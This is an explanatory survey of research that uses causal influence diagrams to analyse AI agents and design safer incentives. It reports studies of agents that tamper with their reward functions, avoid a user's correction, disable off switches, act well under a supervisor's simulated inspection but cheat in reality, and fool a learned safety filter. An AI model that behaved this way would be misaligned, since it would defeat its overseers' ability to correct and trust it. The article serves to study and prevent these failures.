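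This works only if the observer knows the mouse's utility. If cheese on the right were worth 3 to the mouse and cheese on the left only 1, it would switch when the probability reached 0.25, at *m* = 0.0625. An observer who thought both were worth the same would conclude that *r* was about 0.47.

### From beliefs to causes

The same method can reveal what the mouse believes about causes. Suppose there is a lamp by the floor, which the mouse can't see. We tell the mouse that we will hold the lamp on, hold it off or leave it alone, and we find the switching point in each case.

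| Lamp | Where we put the cheese | Share at which the mouse switches | Probability of cheese on the right without our moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held on | Right | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Held off | Left | 0.444 | 0.9 |
| Left alone | Right | 0.2 | 0.375 |

We can recover a small causal model using only the mouse's choices between left and right. The first two rows differ, so the mouse treats the lamp as a cause of where the cheese is. If it thought the cheese's location determined the lamp, or the two were unrelated, holding the lamp on or off would make no difference. The third row shows how often the mouse expects the lamp to be on. If that probability is *l*, then 0.2*l* + 0.9(1 − *l*) = 0.375, so *l* is 0.75.

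Richens and Everitt's proof extends this to larger graphs. It starts with the direct causes of utility, which are known from the utility function, and works back to their causes. Each step uses two changes. Under the first, decision *d*₁ is better than *d*₂ by an unknown amount A. The second fixes all the variables so that *d*₂ is better by an amount B, which follows from the utility function. If the first change applies in a share *q* of cases and the second in the rest, the agent is indifferent when *q*A = (1 − *q*)B. The value of *q* at which the agent switches decisions therefore gives A, and so the missing probability. In the first row of the table, *q* is 0.625 and B is 1, so A is 0.6, which is the advantage of left over right when the cheese is on the right 20 percent of the time.

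### What the theorem requires

The theorem is about an agent with one decision and one utility. It has four main conditions:

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables there are, including any common causes.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The decision does not affect any other variable that affects utility.
- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" interventions, and knows which mixture applies.

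A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. It can set the cheese's location to a constant, or swap left and right. A mixture picks among such interventions with known probabilities, as we did with the cheese. Richens and Everitt chose this class because defining it doesn't require knowing the graph. An intervention that made the cheese's location depend on the lamp would create a cycle if the lamp already depended on the cheese.

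These are pre-policy interventions, so they can affect the agent's choice even through a variable with no response incentive, such as the lamp that the mouse can't see.

If the agent acts optimally under every such mixture, its policies determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly. This holds for almost all models that meet the conditions. The exceptions depend on coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

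Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows for regret, which is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and what the agent achieves. If regret never exceeds δ, an observer can recover an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. With a regret of up to 0.05, the mouse that believes the probability is 0.2 might switch anywhere between *m* = 0.344 and *m* = 0.406, so the observer's estimate could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.24. With a regret of at most 0.01, the range is 0.19 to 0.21. Errors like these can hide weak causes. If the lamp changed the probability only from 0.20 to 0.22, the choices of a mouse with a regret of up to 0.05 might not reveal the change.

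Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret, so they call such a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An agent that is robust in pursuing one goal therefore provides enough information to pursue any other goal that depends on the same variables. For example, one could calculate how a mouse that avoids cheese should behave from the choices of a mouse that looks for it.

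An agent also can't always learn what causes what from observation alone. Suppose a mouse has watched both the lamp and the cheese in thousands of runs where nobody interfered. A keeper may look at the lamp before placing the cheese, or may set the lamp to match the cheese, and both explanations fit what the mouse saw. If somebody now switches the lamp off by hand, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.375 under the second, so the mouse should go right in the first case and left in the second. Watching more runs without interference wouldn't show which explanation is correct. In general, a training method can guarantee good performance under all these changes only if the data and the method's assumptions together determine what causes what.

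### Agents that act on their surroundings

The third condition excludes the mouse on ice, because the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects its utility. The condition also excludes most robots. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says the condition restricts the theorem to a very limited set of tasks. Richens and Everitt had expected that it mainly simplified the proofs, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the theorem without it.

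The algorithm in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) instead requires the observer to already know the part of the graph around the decision, and how the decision's direct effects depend on their causes. It also requires that the decision affect utility both directly and through other variables. In their example, an AI system controls a sprinkler, and it gains utility when the grass is wet but loses utility for using water.

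The mouse on ice has no such direct penalty, but it shows why some prior knowledge is necessary. The advantage of going right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), with *p* for the ice and *q* for the cheese. Moving the cheese or swapping the mouse's final position in some share of runs changes the second factor or the overall sign, but 2*p* − 1 remains a common factor. The mouse therefore switches at the same points whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.9. The observer can work out *p* if slipping is a separate variable and the observer knows that a mouse that slips lands on the opposite side. If forcing the mouse to slip in a third of the runs makes it indifferent, then (2/3) × *p* = 0.5, so *p* is 0.75.

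With several agents, one robust agent can be enough to recover the model, which then gives the best policies for the others. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example in which two agents share a utility, and the first agent's choices reveal that the variable the second observes is irrelevant to the task. These results assume exactly optimal policies. At publication, Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on extending them to agents with some regret.

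### Many goals in one world

An agent may also reveal what it knows by pursuing different goals in a world that stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that sees the complete state of its environment and receives a goal. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probability of moving from one to another depends only on the current state and action. Goals can be sequences of up to *n* steps and can include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

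Suppose we ask the mouse to go right from the middle of the ice 100 times. Before starting, it must commit to landing on the right either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and it succeeds if the result matches. A mouse that lands where it chose with probability 0.75 does best to commit to "more than *k*" when *k* is 74 or less, and to "at most *k*" from 75 onwards. We can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.75, which we could not infer from the mouse's choices when looking for cheese.

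Richens and colleagues prove that questions of this kind recover every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the mouse's probability of 0.75, with goals of up to 101 steps, the limit is 0.061 if the agent is optimal and 0.087 if it succeeds half as often as the best agent. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, the limit for the less successful agent falls to 0.009. So an agent that often fails must still have accurate information if it does reasonably well at very long tasks. But it may know little about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit at 101 steps is 0.014, so the agent might act as though the event never happened.

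The result does not extend to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. If the mouse only wants to be on the right after its next move, and it chooses to go right, we learn that going right is at least as likely to get it there as going left, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal without placing any limit on the individual transition probabilities.

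They also tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training, the agents could handle longer goals, and the recovered probabilities became more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the rate expected from the theorem for an agent that meets its conditions.

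An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to cope with many changes to its environment. To plan, the mouse needs to know how its actions affect the next state of the lamp and the cheese together. Whether the lamp affects the cheese or the cheese affects the lamp within a single moment matters only if someone changes one of them directly.

### When the agent cannot see everything

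Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, but points out that if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then nobody can recover them from its behaviour.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of test tasks. This assumption fits the trained agents above, which did well on average but failed at some goals. Nayebi also asks what an agent that can't see the full state must be able to predict about its future observations.

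Bets at even odds can't distinguish an agent that gives an event a probability of 0.6 from one that gives it 0.9, since both always bet on the event. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that gives the event a probability of 0.2 prefers betting on the event to entering either of the first two lotteries, which gives an estimate of 2/10. The lottery serves the same purpose as moving the cheese in a known share of runs, but it doesn't interfere with the event.

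If there are K lotteries and the agent's average regret is a fraction δ of the best possible result, the average squared error of these estimates is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1 percent. With one lottery, the estimates could be off by 0.5 even for a perfect agent, so they reveal almost nothing about the size of the probability.

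Nayebi also shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose the mouse sees a keeper walk left or right, equally often, and the cheese is on that side 90 percent of the time. When the mouse chooses, the keeper has gone and the floor looks the same in both cases. A mouse that remembers where the keeper went can succeed 90 percent of the time, while one that doesn't will succeed half the time, whatever rule it follows. A high enough success rate therefore proves that something in the mouse distinguishes the two cases.

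None of these methods recovers everything a structural causal model contains. For example, we can't tell from the mouse's best choices whether a mouse that slipped after choosing to go right would also have slipped had it chosen to go left. Nayebi proves more generally that even perfect knowledge of what each action would bring about is not enough to answer such counterfactual questions.

### What counts as having a model

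An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, argues that the titles of these papers misleadingly suggest that robust agents have models of the world inside them. On this view, a system has a world model only if some part of it represents the world and the rest consults that part. The theorem shows only that an outsider could construct a model by asking the agent enough questions. Similarly, one can construct a utility function for anyone whose choices are consistent enough, but this doesn't show that they calculate utilities in their heads.

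A mouse could choose between left and right by consulting a long list with an entry for each setting of the lamp and each share *m*, in steps of 0.001. The list contains no statement about what lamps cause, but an observer could read the switching points off it and calculate all the probabilities in the table. The list therefore contains a causal model in the sense that matters for the theorem, though not in the post's sense.

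This disagreement is partly about words, and Richens and colleagues concede the main point. They say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. But the list would be impractical for a larger problem. A variable with two values has four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to either value, or swap the values), so 20 such variables have about a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures of them. A system of realistic size that handled them all would have to calculate its answers from something much more compact. A causal model is an obvious candidate, although the theorem doesn't prove the system would use one.

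Evidence about an agent's internal structure has to come from examining its internals. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This suggests that the model used the representation, which observing its moves alone could not have established. However, the representation describes the current position, whereas the theorems concern how actions and events change the world.

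The "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows that under certain conditions a good controller's actions are a fixed function of the system's state. As Richens and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite the theorem for that claim. A controller that always does the same thing, like the clockwork toy, also acts as a fixed function of the state. The newer theorems exclude the toy by requiring good performance across circumstances that call for different actions.

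### How the agent finds out

The Alignment Forum post also objects that the theorem's agent is informed of each change directly, from outside its environment, while real agents have to detect changes themselves. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection. They argue that adapting to a change is easier for an agent that is told about it, so any knowledge that agent needs is also needed by an agent that has to detect the change.

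That reply works for an agent that adapts to a change immediately, which is the kind they have in mind, but not for a real mouse that learns by trial and error. Suppose we give such a mouse hundreds of runs with the lamp held on, then hundreds with it held off, for every share *m*. Once it has settled into a habit each time, its choices will produce the same table as before. But the mouse may never have known that the lamp mattered. It learned where the cheese was on each new floor, and we discovered the lamp's effect by comparing the floors. To find out what an agent knew beforehand, we have to look at its first choice after it hears of a change.

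A first choice can also reveal a mistake. Suppose a mouse wrongly believes that the lamp has no effect and that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.375. Whatever we tell it about the lamp, it switches at *m* = 0.2, so we recover a graph without an arrow from the lamp. This graph matches the mouse's beliefs but not the world. With the lamp off, the mouse goes left and finds the cheese 10 percent of the time, when it could have found it 90 percent of the time. We are justified in treating a recovered model as true only when the agent's regret is low. Richens and colleagues show that if we assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is right.

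This second use may be more practical for present AI systems, because nobody expects them to cope with every possible change. Ceriscioli hopes to find out, for example, what an agent thinks it can safely manipulate in its surroundings. Even a few questions can give partial answers. If the mouse goes left at *m* = 0.3 and right at *m* = 0.4, the probability it assigns to the right-hand side is between about 0.17 and 0.29. But every such estimate depends on knowing the agent's utility, which for a trained system is often as uncertain as its beliefs.

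## Analysing AI designs with influence diagrams

The designers of an AI system, unlike outside observers, write the reward that training will maximise. If they provisionally assume that the trained system will pursue this reward, they can draw its influence diagram before building it. They can then look for variables on a directed path from the system's actions to its reward, which are the ones that may have an instrumental control incentive. If the system should not influence one of these variables, they can change the design.

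### Tampering with the reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function usually computes the reward from information about the state of the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers agents that can change this program, or the feedback that people use to update it. In the paper's diagram, each action affects the next state and the next version of the reward function, which together determine the next reward. The designers want the agent to earn reward through the state, but the path through the reward function means that the agent may also have an incentive to tamper with the function.

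Suppose a toy mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese, which it can do 70 percent of the time. It can instead roll onto a switch that makes the reward function return 1 on every run, even without cheese. An agent that maximises whatever its reward function will later return prefers the switch, because it expects 1 from the switch and only 0.7 from looking for the cheese. If the agent instead judges futures by its current reward function, it values the switch at 0, because the switch brings no cheese. Everitt and colleagues trace this second design to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007.

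The designers may want to correct the reward function later, and the agent's actions after that would serve a goal it doesn't have now. An agent that plans for this has a reason to prevent the correction, because its action can affect the reward through the path action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward as judged by the current reward function. The designers can remove this path by making the agent choose each action as if its current reward function would also guide all its later actions.

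A small grid world shows the difference. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area).

The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip each setting by standing on a particular square.

| Agent | What it uses to judge a future state | Its best policy |
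|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward function in force at that time | Sets both values to 1 and collects everything |
| Current reward function, planning for changes | The reward function it has now | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | The reward function it has now | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | Its best estimate of what the user wants | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
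| Counterfactual | The reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function, provided the graph is right to omit two arrows. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must reward states of the world, not versions of itself. The first condition fails if others can read the agent's program, since the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. A drawback of ignoring changes is that the agent has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

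The direct learner treats what the user wants as an unknown that no action can alter. Its only incentive regarding the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could also get information by interrogating the user forcefully. The designers must also specify how feedback depends on what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

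An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid world, it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that has just taped up a picture still believes that the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward for the picture. However, the reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent could exploit any errors.

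### Recommending posts by predicted clicks

In their 2021 paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to a program that recommends posts. The program observes a model of the user's original opinions and chooses posts. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions together determine how often the user clicks. If clicks are the utility, the influenced opinions lie on a path from decision to utility, so the program may have an incentive to manipulate them.

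They remedied this by rewarding the program for predicted clicks, calculated from the posts and the model of the original opinions. The posts still influence the user, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the utility. The criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

Kenton and colleagues objected that this conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. For example, suppose the program can show either two calm posts or two angry ones. Users click on a calm post half the time. They click on an angry post 40 percent of the time, or 80 percent if they have just read another angry post.

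| Posts | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from users who saw two posts | Clicks predicted from users who saw one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two angry | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A model fitted to users who saw pairs of posts has learned that anger makes people click, so the program shows two angry posts. If reading an angry post had no effect on people, the fitted model would predict 0.8 for that pair and the program would choose the calm posts. So the program's policy adapts to how its posts change people, although no path in the diagram runs through their opinions.

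The mechanised graph shows the missing connection, with one arrow from the mechanism of the influenced opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks and another from there to the decision rule. The first arrow violates Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting what a diagram implies about incentives, which is that only decision rules may depend on other mechanisms.

Everitt and colleagues had warned in their text that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training it on posts offered individually, as in the right-hand column. The two groups agree about which design is safe but disagree about whether anyone could tell from the diagram. Kenton and colleagues are right that no one could, because both versions of the program have the same diagram.

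The problem also arises outside recommendations. Developers often fit a reward function to people's ratings of a system's answers. If flattery had made the raters more generous, the fitted function would reward flattery, and a diagram that omitted the fitting would not show why.

### Leaving a path out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for removing an unwanted path. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Examples are a person's political beliefs and the price of an asset that the law forbids traders to manipulate.

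The agent's objective then counts only the effects of its action that don't pass through the delicate part, Z. If a is the action and ā a default action, the agent maximises

E[U with action a, but with Z as it would have been under ā].

If the default is to show calm posts, two angry posts score 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, because the calculation leaves out the anger they cause. The program therefore shows calm posts. Freezing a model of the user's original preferences, as in the remedy above, is a special case of this approach. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z because its objective has no path through Z.

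In one test environment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective, which is calculated as if the person stayed where they were, takes the long way.

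If the agent makes a random move one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident, then takes the short way because it is now clear. Its average reward is 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. But the agent's objective gives it no reason to care where the person is, so it also has no incentive to pull anyone out of the river.

The method needs a default that people trust and a way to work out what value Z would have had under it. Designers can simulate a trustworthy policy, assume a rule for how Z normally changes, or freeze Z at its present value. Whichever they choose, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

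Experiments alone cannot measure the objective, except for effects within a single step. An action changes the ordinary state of the world, which then affects reward both directly and through Z. The objective requires the ordinary state to have its new value on the direct route and its default value on the route through Z. Nobody can observe both values in the same case, so the designers have to calculate the objective in a simulation or add assumptions about how the counterfactual cases relate.

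The most demanding assumption is that Z is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without stability by simulating 20 recommendation programs and users who grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Every version of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

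They think political preferences might be stable enough, since people already withstand many competing attempts to persuade them. This is more plausible for an occasional advertisement than for a feed that someone reads for hours a day. If the posts that interest a user most also happen to radicalise them, a program designed only to interest the user will still radicalise them.

### Agents whose actions people can override

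A supervisor may stop a robot before it does something dangerous, so the action carried out differs from the one the robot chose. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) ask whether a learning agent will then try to avoid being overridden. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their added rule gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the agent's whole policy.

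The agent could gain by steering towards situations where nobody can override it, for example by disabling its off switch. It could also adjust its policy so as not to trigger the override. Whether it learns to do either depends on the learning method. Three of the methods they study estimate the value of an action as

immediate reward + γ × (value of the next action),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The methods differ in which next action they count.

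| Method | Next action it counts | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out, after any override | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None; it compares whole policies by total reward | Yes | No |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa assume that the agent's next choice will take effect. Langlois and Everitt prove that both end up with the policy that would be best if nobody overrode the agent's actions, provided they keep trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa must also gradually stop exploring. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but ignores the present one, and in some environments it has no stable solution.

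The right-hand column shows the drawback of ignoring overrides. In that environment, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent often moves at random. Q-learning ignores this stumbling as it would a supervisor's interference, so the agent drinks. The designers can correct this by recording the action the agent intended and treating the stumbling as part of the environment. This doesn't work if the way actions are changed depends on the agent's whole policy.

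In another experiment, a supervisor inspects the agent's whole policy. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the other one 10 percent of the time. It can complete either task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest completion is 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw gives 1 more. Before the agent does the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

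| Policy | Task chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well when simulated and cheats in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, because they cheat openly and so reveal the flaw. These results come from very small environments and from methods that store a separate value for every state and action, or search over whole policies, so they don't establish how a large neural network would behave.

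The original diagram drew the policy as a decision node with an information link from the override rule, which suggests that the agent observes the rule before it acts. In Kenton and colleagues' corrected version, each decision affects the next state only through a separate node for the action carried out. The policy and the override rule become mechanism variables, with an arrow from the rule to the policy because the best policy depends on the rule. This graph assumes an agent that adapts perfectly. It suits evolution strategies, but for an agent trained by Q-learning, varying the override rule would reveal no arrow from the rule to the policy.

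### Asking a system what it knows

To reward an agent for what it believes, or to learn from it, people need it to answer honestly about things they can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to study whether training can guarantee honest answers. The problem comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

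In one example, an AI system reads code and says whether it is correct. An engineer gives a verdict, and the system earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. During training, the engineer can tell whether the code is correct, so the graph has an arrow from correctness to the verdict. Later, the system will see code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The engineer then has to guess, so the graph no longer has that arrow.

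Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's model of the world. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman, for example, can give an honest answer that is not truthful. But a sufficiently capable system with enough information to identify the truth is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train honesty.

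Two policies get perfect scores in training. One outputs whether the code is correct, and the other outputs what the engineer would conclude. Their answers differ only on code that the engineer would misjudge. A training method that doesn't favour one perfect-scoring system over another may produce either policy. This is the main theorem, and it holds even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, as long as the engineer would make one under some conditions outside it.

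A companion theorem covers engineers who make predictable mistakes during training. If they always pass a certain kind of faulty code, a system earns the most reward by calling that code "correct". Every system that maximises reward under all conditions then learns to imitate the engineers.

The title suggests a stronger result than this. The main theorem shows that the wrong policy is possible, but not how likely it is, and the result depends mainly on the assumption that training favours no solution over another. Real training methods do favour some solutions, though nobody knows whether they favour honest ones. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty based only on feedback about behaviour, but it does not cover methods that examine a system's internals.

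Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers think in terms of the same variables, and they consider only questions about those variables' values. Their results on predictable mistakes and on when honesty matches truth depend on the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents, so they don't cover cases such as a forecast of bankruptcy that comes true because it scares off investors.

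### Diagrams in the agent's own prompt

A language model can also draw an influence diagram for itself and consult it before acting. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) give a model the task and its available actions, and ask it to build a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. Another function checks for errors such as cycles. The program then adds the diagram to the prompt as text, and the model has to reason about the likely consequences of each action. It can revise the diagram as it learns more.

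They tested this on 4,050 cases in which a model had to write or run harmful code, and compared it with a basic prompt and an existing prompt that told the model to put safety first.

| Model | Refused: basic prompt | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Harm done: basic prompt | Harm done: safety prompt | Harm done: diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 70% | 54% | 42% |
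| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 73% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 64% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 73% | 60% | 52% |

The gain was larger on risky phone tasks, where GPT-4o refused 54 percentage points more often than with a safety prompt. It was smaller on a set of openly harmful requests. On harmless phone tasks, success fell by up to 14 percent for GPT-4o and Claude, mainly because the models asked for permission before reading text messages.

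The diagrams clearly helped these models, all from 2024, but the models still did harm in at least a third of the coding cases. The comparison with safety prompts doesn't show that causal structure caused the improvement. A model might do as well if the prompt made it write an equally long list of consequences without any arrows.

This use is closer to Howard and Matheson's than to the others in this section, because the diagram helps a decision-maker choose. The model lists safety as a goal in the diagram, but it may not act on the goals it lists, so the diagram isn't evidence of the goals it actually pursues.

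### Building large models from parts

Diagrams of real organisations or computer systems would have far more variables than these examples. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) proposes a way to assemble them from smaller models. A smaller model can have open inputs, which are variables with neither a function nor a probability distribution, and another model can supply them. Decisions can also have limits that depend on earlier variables. For example, an agent may be unable to spend more money than it has.

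In their introductory example, a consumer lives for two periods linked only by savings. Suppose the consumer has 100 to spend now and will earn 20 later, savings earn no interest, and spending c in a period is worth √c. The consumer does best to spend everything in the second period, so savings of s are worth √(20 + s). The model of the first period needs only this formula from the second, and the best choice is to save 40, which allows spending of 60 in each period. Solving the parts in sequence is easier than solving both decisions at once, and the advantage grows with the number of periods.

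The framework covers only one agent, but Benthall and Lujan plan to extend it to several. Joining parts through ordinary variables could also hide the kind of connection that caused trouble with the recommendation program. Fitting a predictor in one part to data from another part connects the two mechanisms, even if no ordinary arrow joins them.

### From the drawing to the trained system

People still draw most of these graphs by hand. Everitt and colleagues note that this is easier for AI systems than for many other subjects, because designers choose much of the causal structure. But the most dangerous arrows may be ones that nobody intended. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which a learned filter blocked an agent's dangerous actions, but the agent learned to produce actions that fooled the filter. Someone who assumed the filter worked properly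 would have had no reason to include that path in the graph.

The criteria concern optimal policies, so the absence of an incentive is also little evidence of how an agent will behave while it is still learning. The clumsy agent had no incentive to push someone into the river, but did so on its way to the ice cream. An agent exploring the grid of rocks and diamonds might likewise step by accident on a square that changes its reward function. If the step can't be undone, the result is much the same as if the agent had taken it deliberately.

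The assumption that the system will pursue the reward in the diagram may be the weakest. Everitt and colleagues say that they analyse the training objective, not whether the trained system adopts it. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of their result, in which a system whose training fits two different goals equally well may pursue the wrong one outside training.

The recommendation program could fail in this way even with a perfectly designed reward. Suppose that, throughout training, the posts with the most predicted clicks also get the most actual clicks. A program that pursues actual clicks then gets as much reward as one that pursues predicted clicks. For the program that pursues actual clicks, the path through the user's opinions still exists, whatever the designers drew in their diagram. To find out which program they have, the designers would need to test it on posts whose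 predicted and actual clicks differ, such as the angry pair, and see which number it follows.
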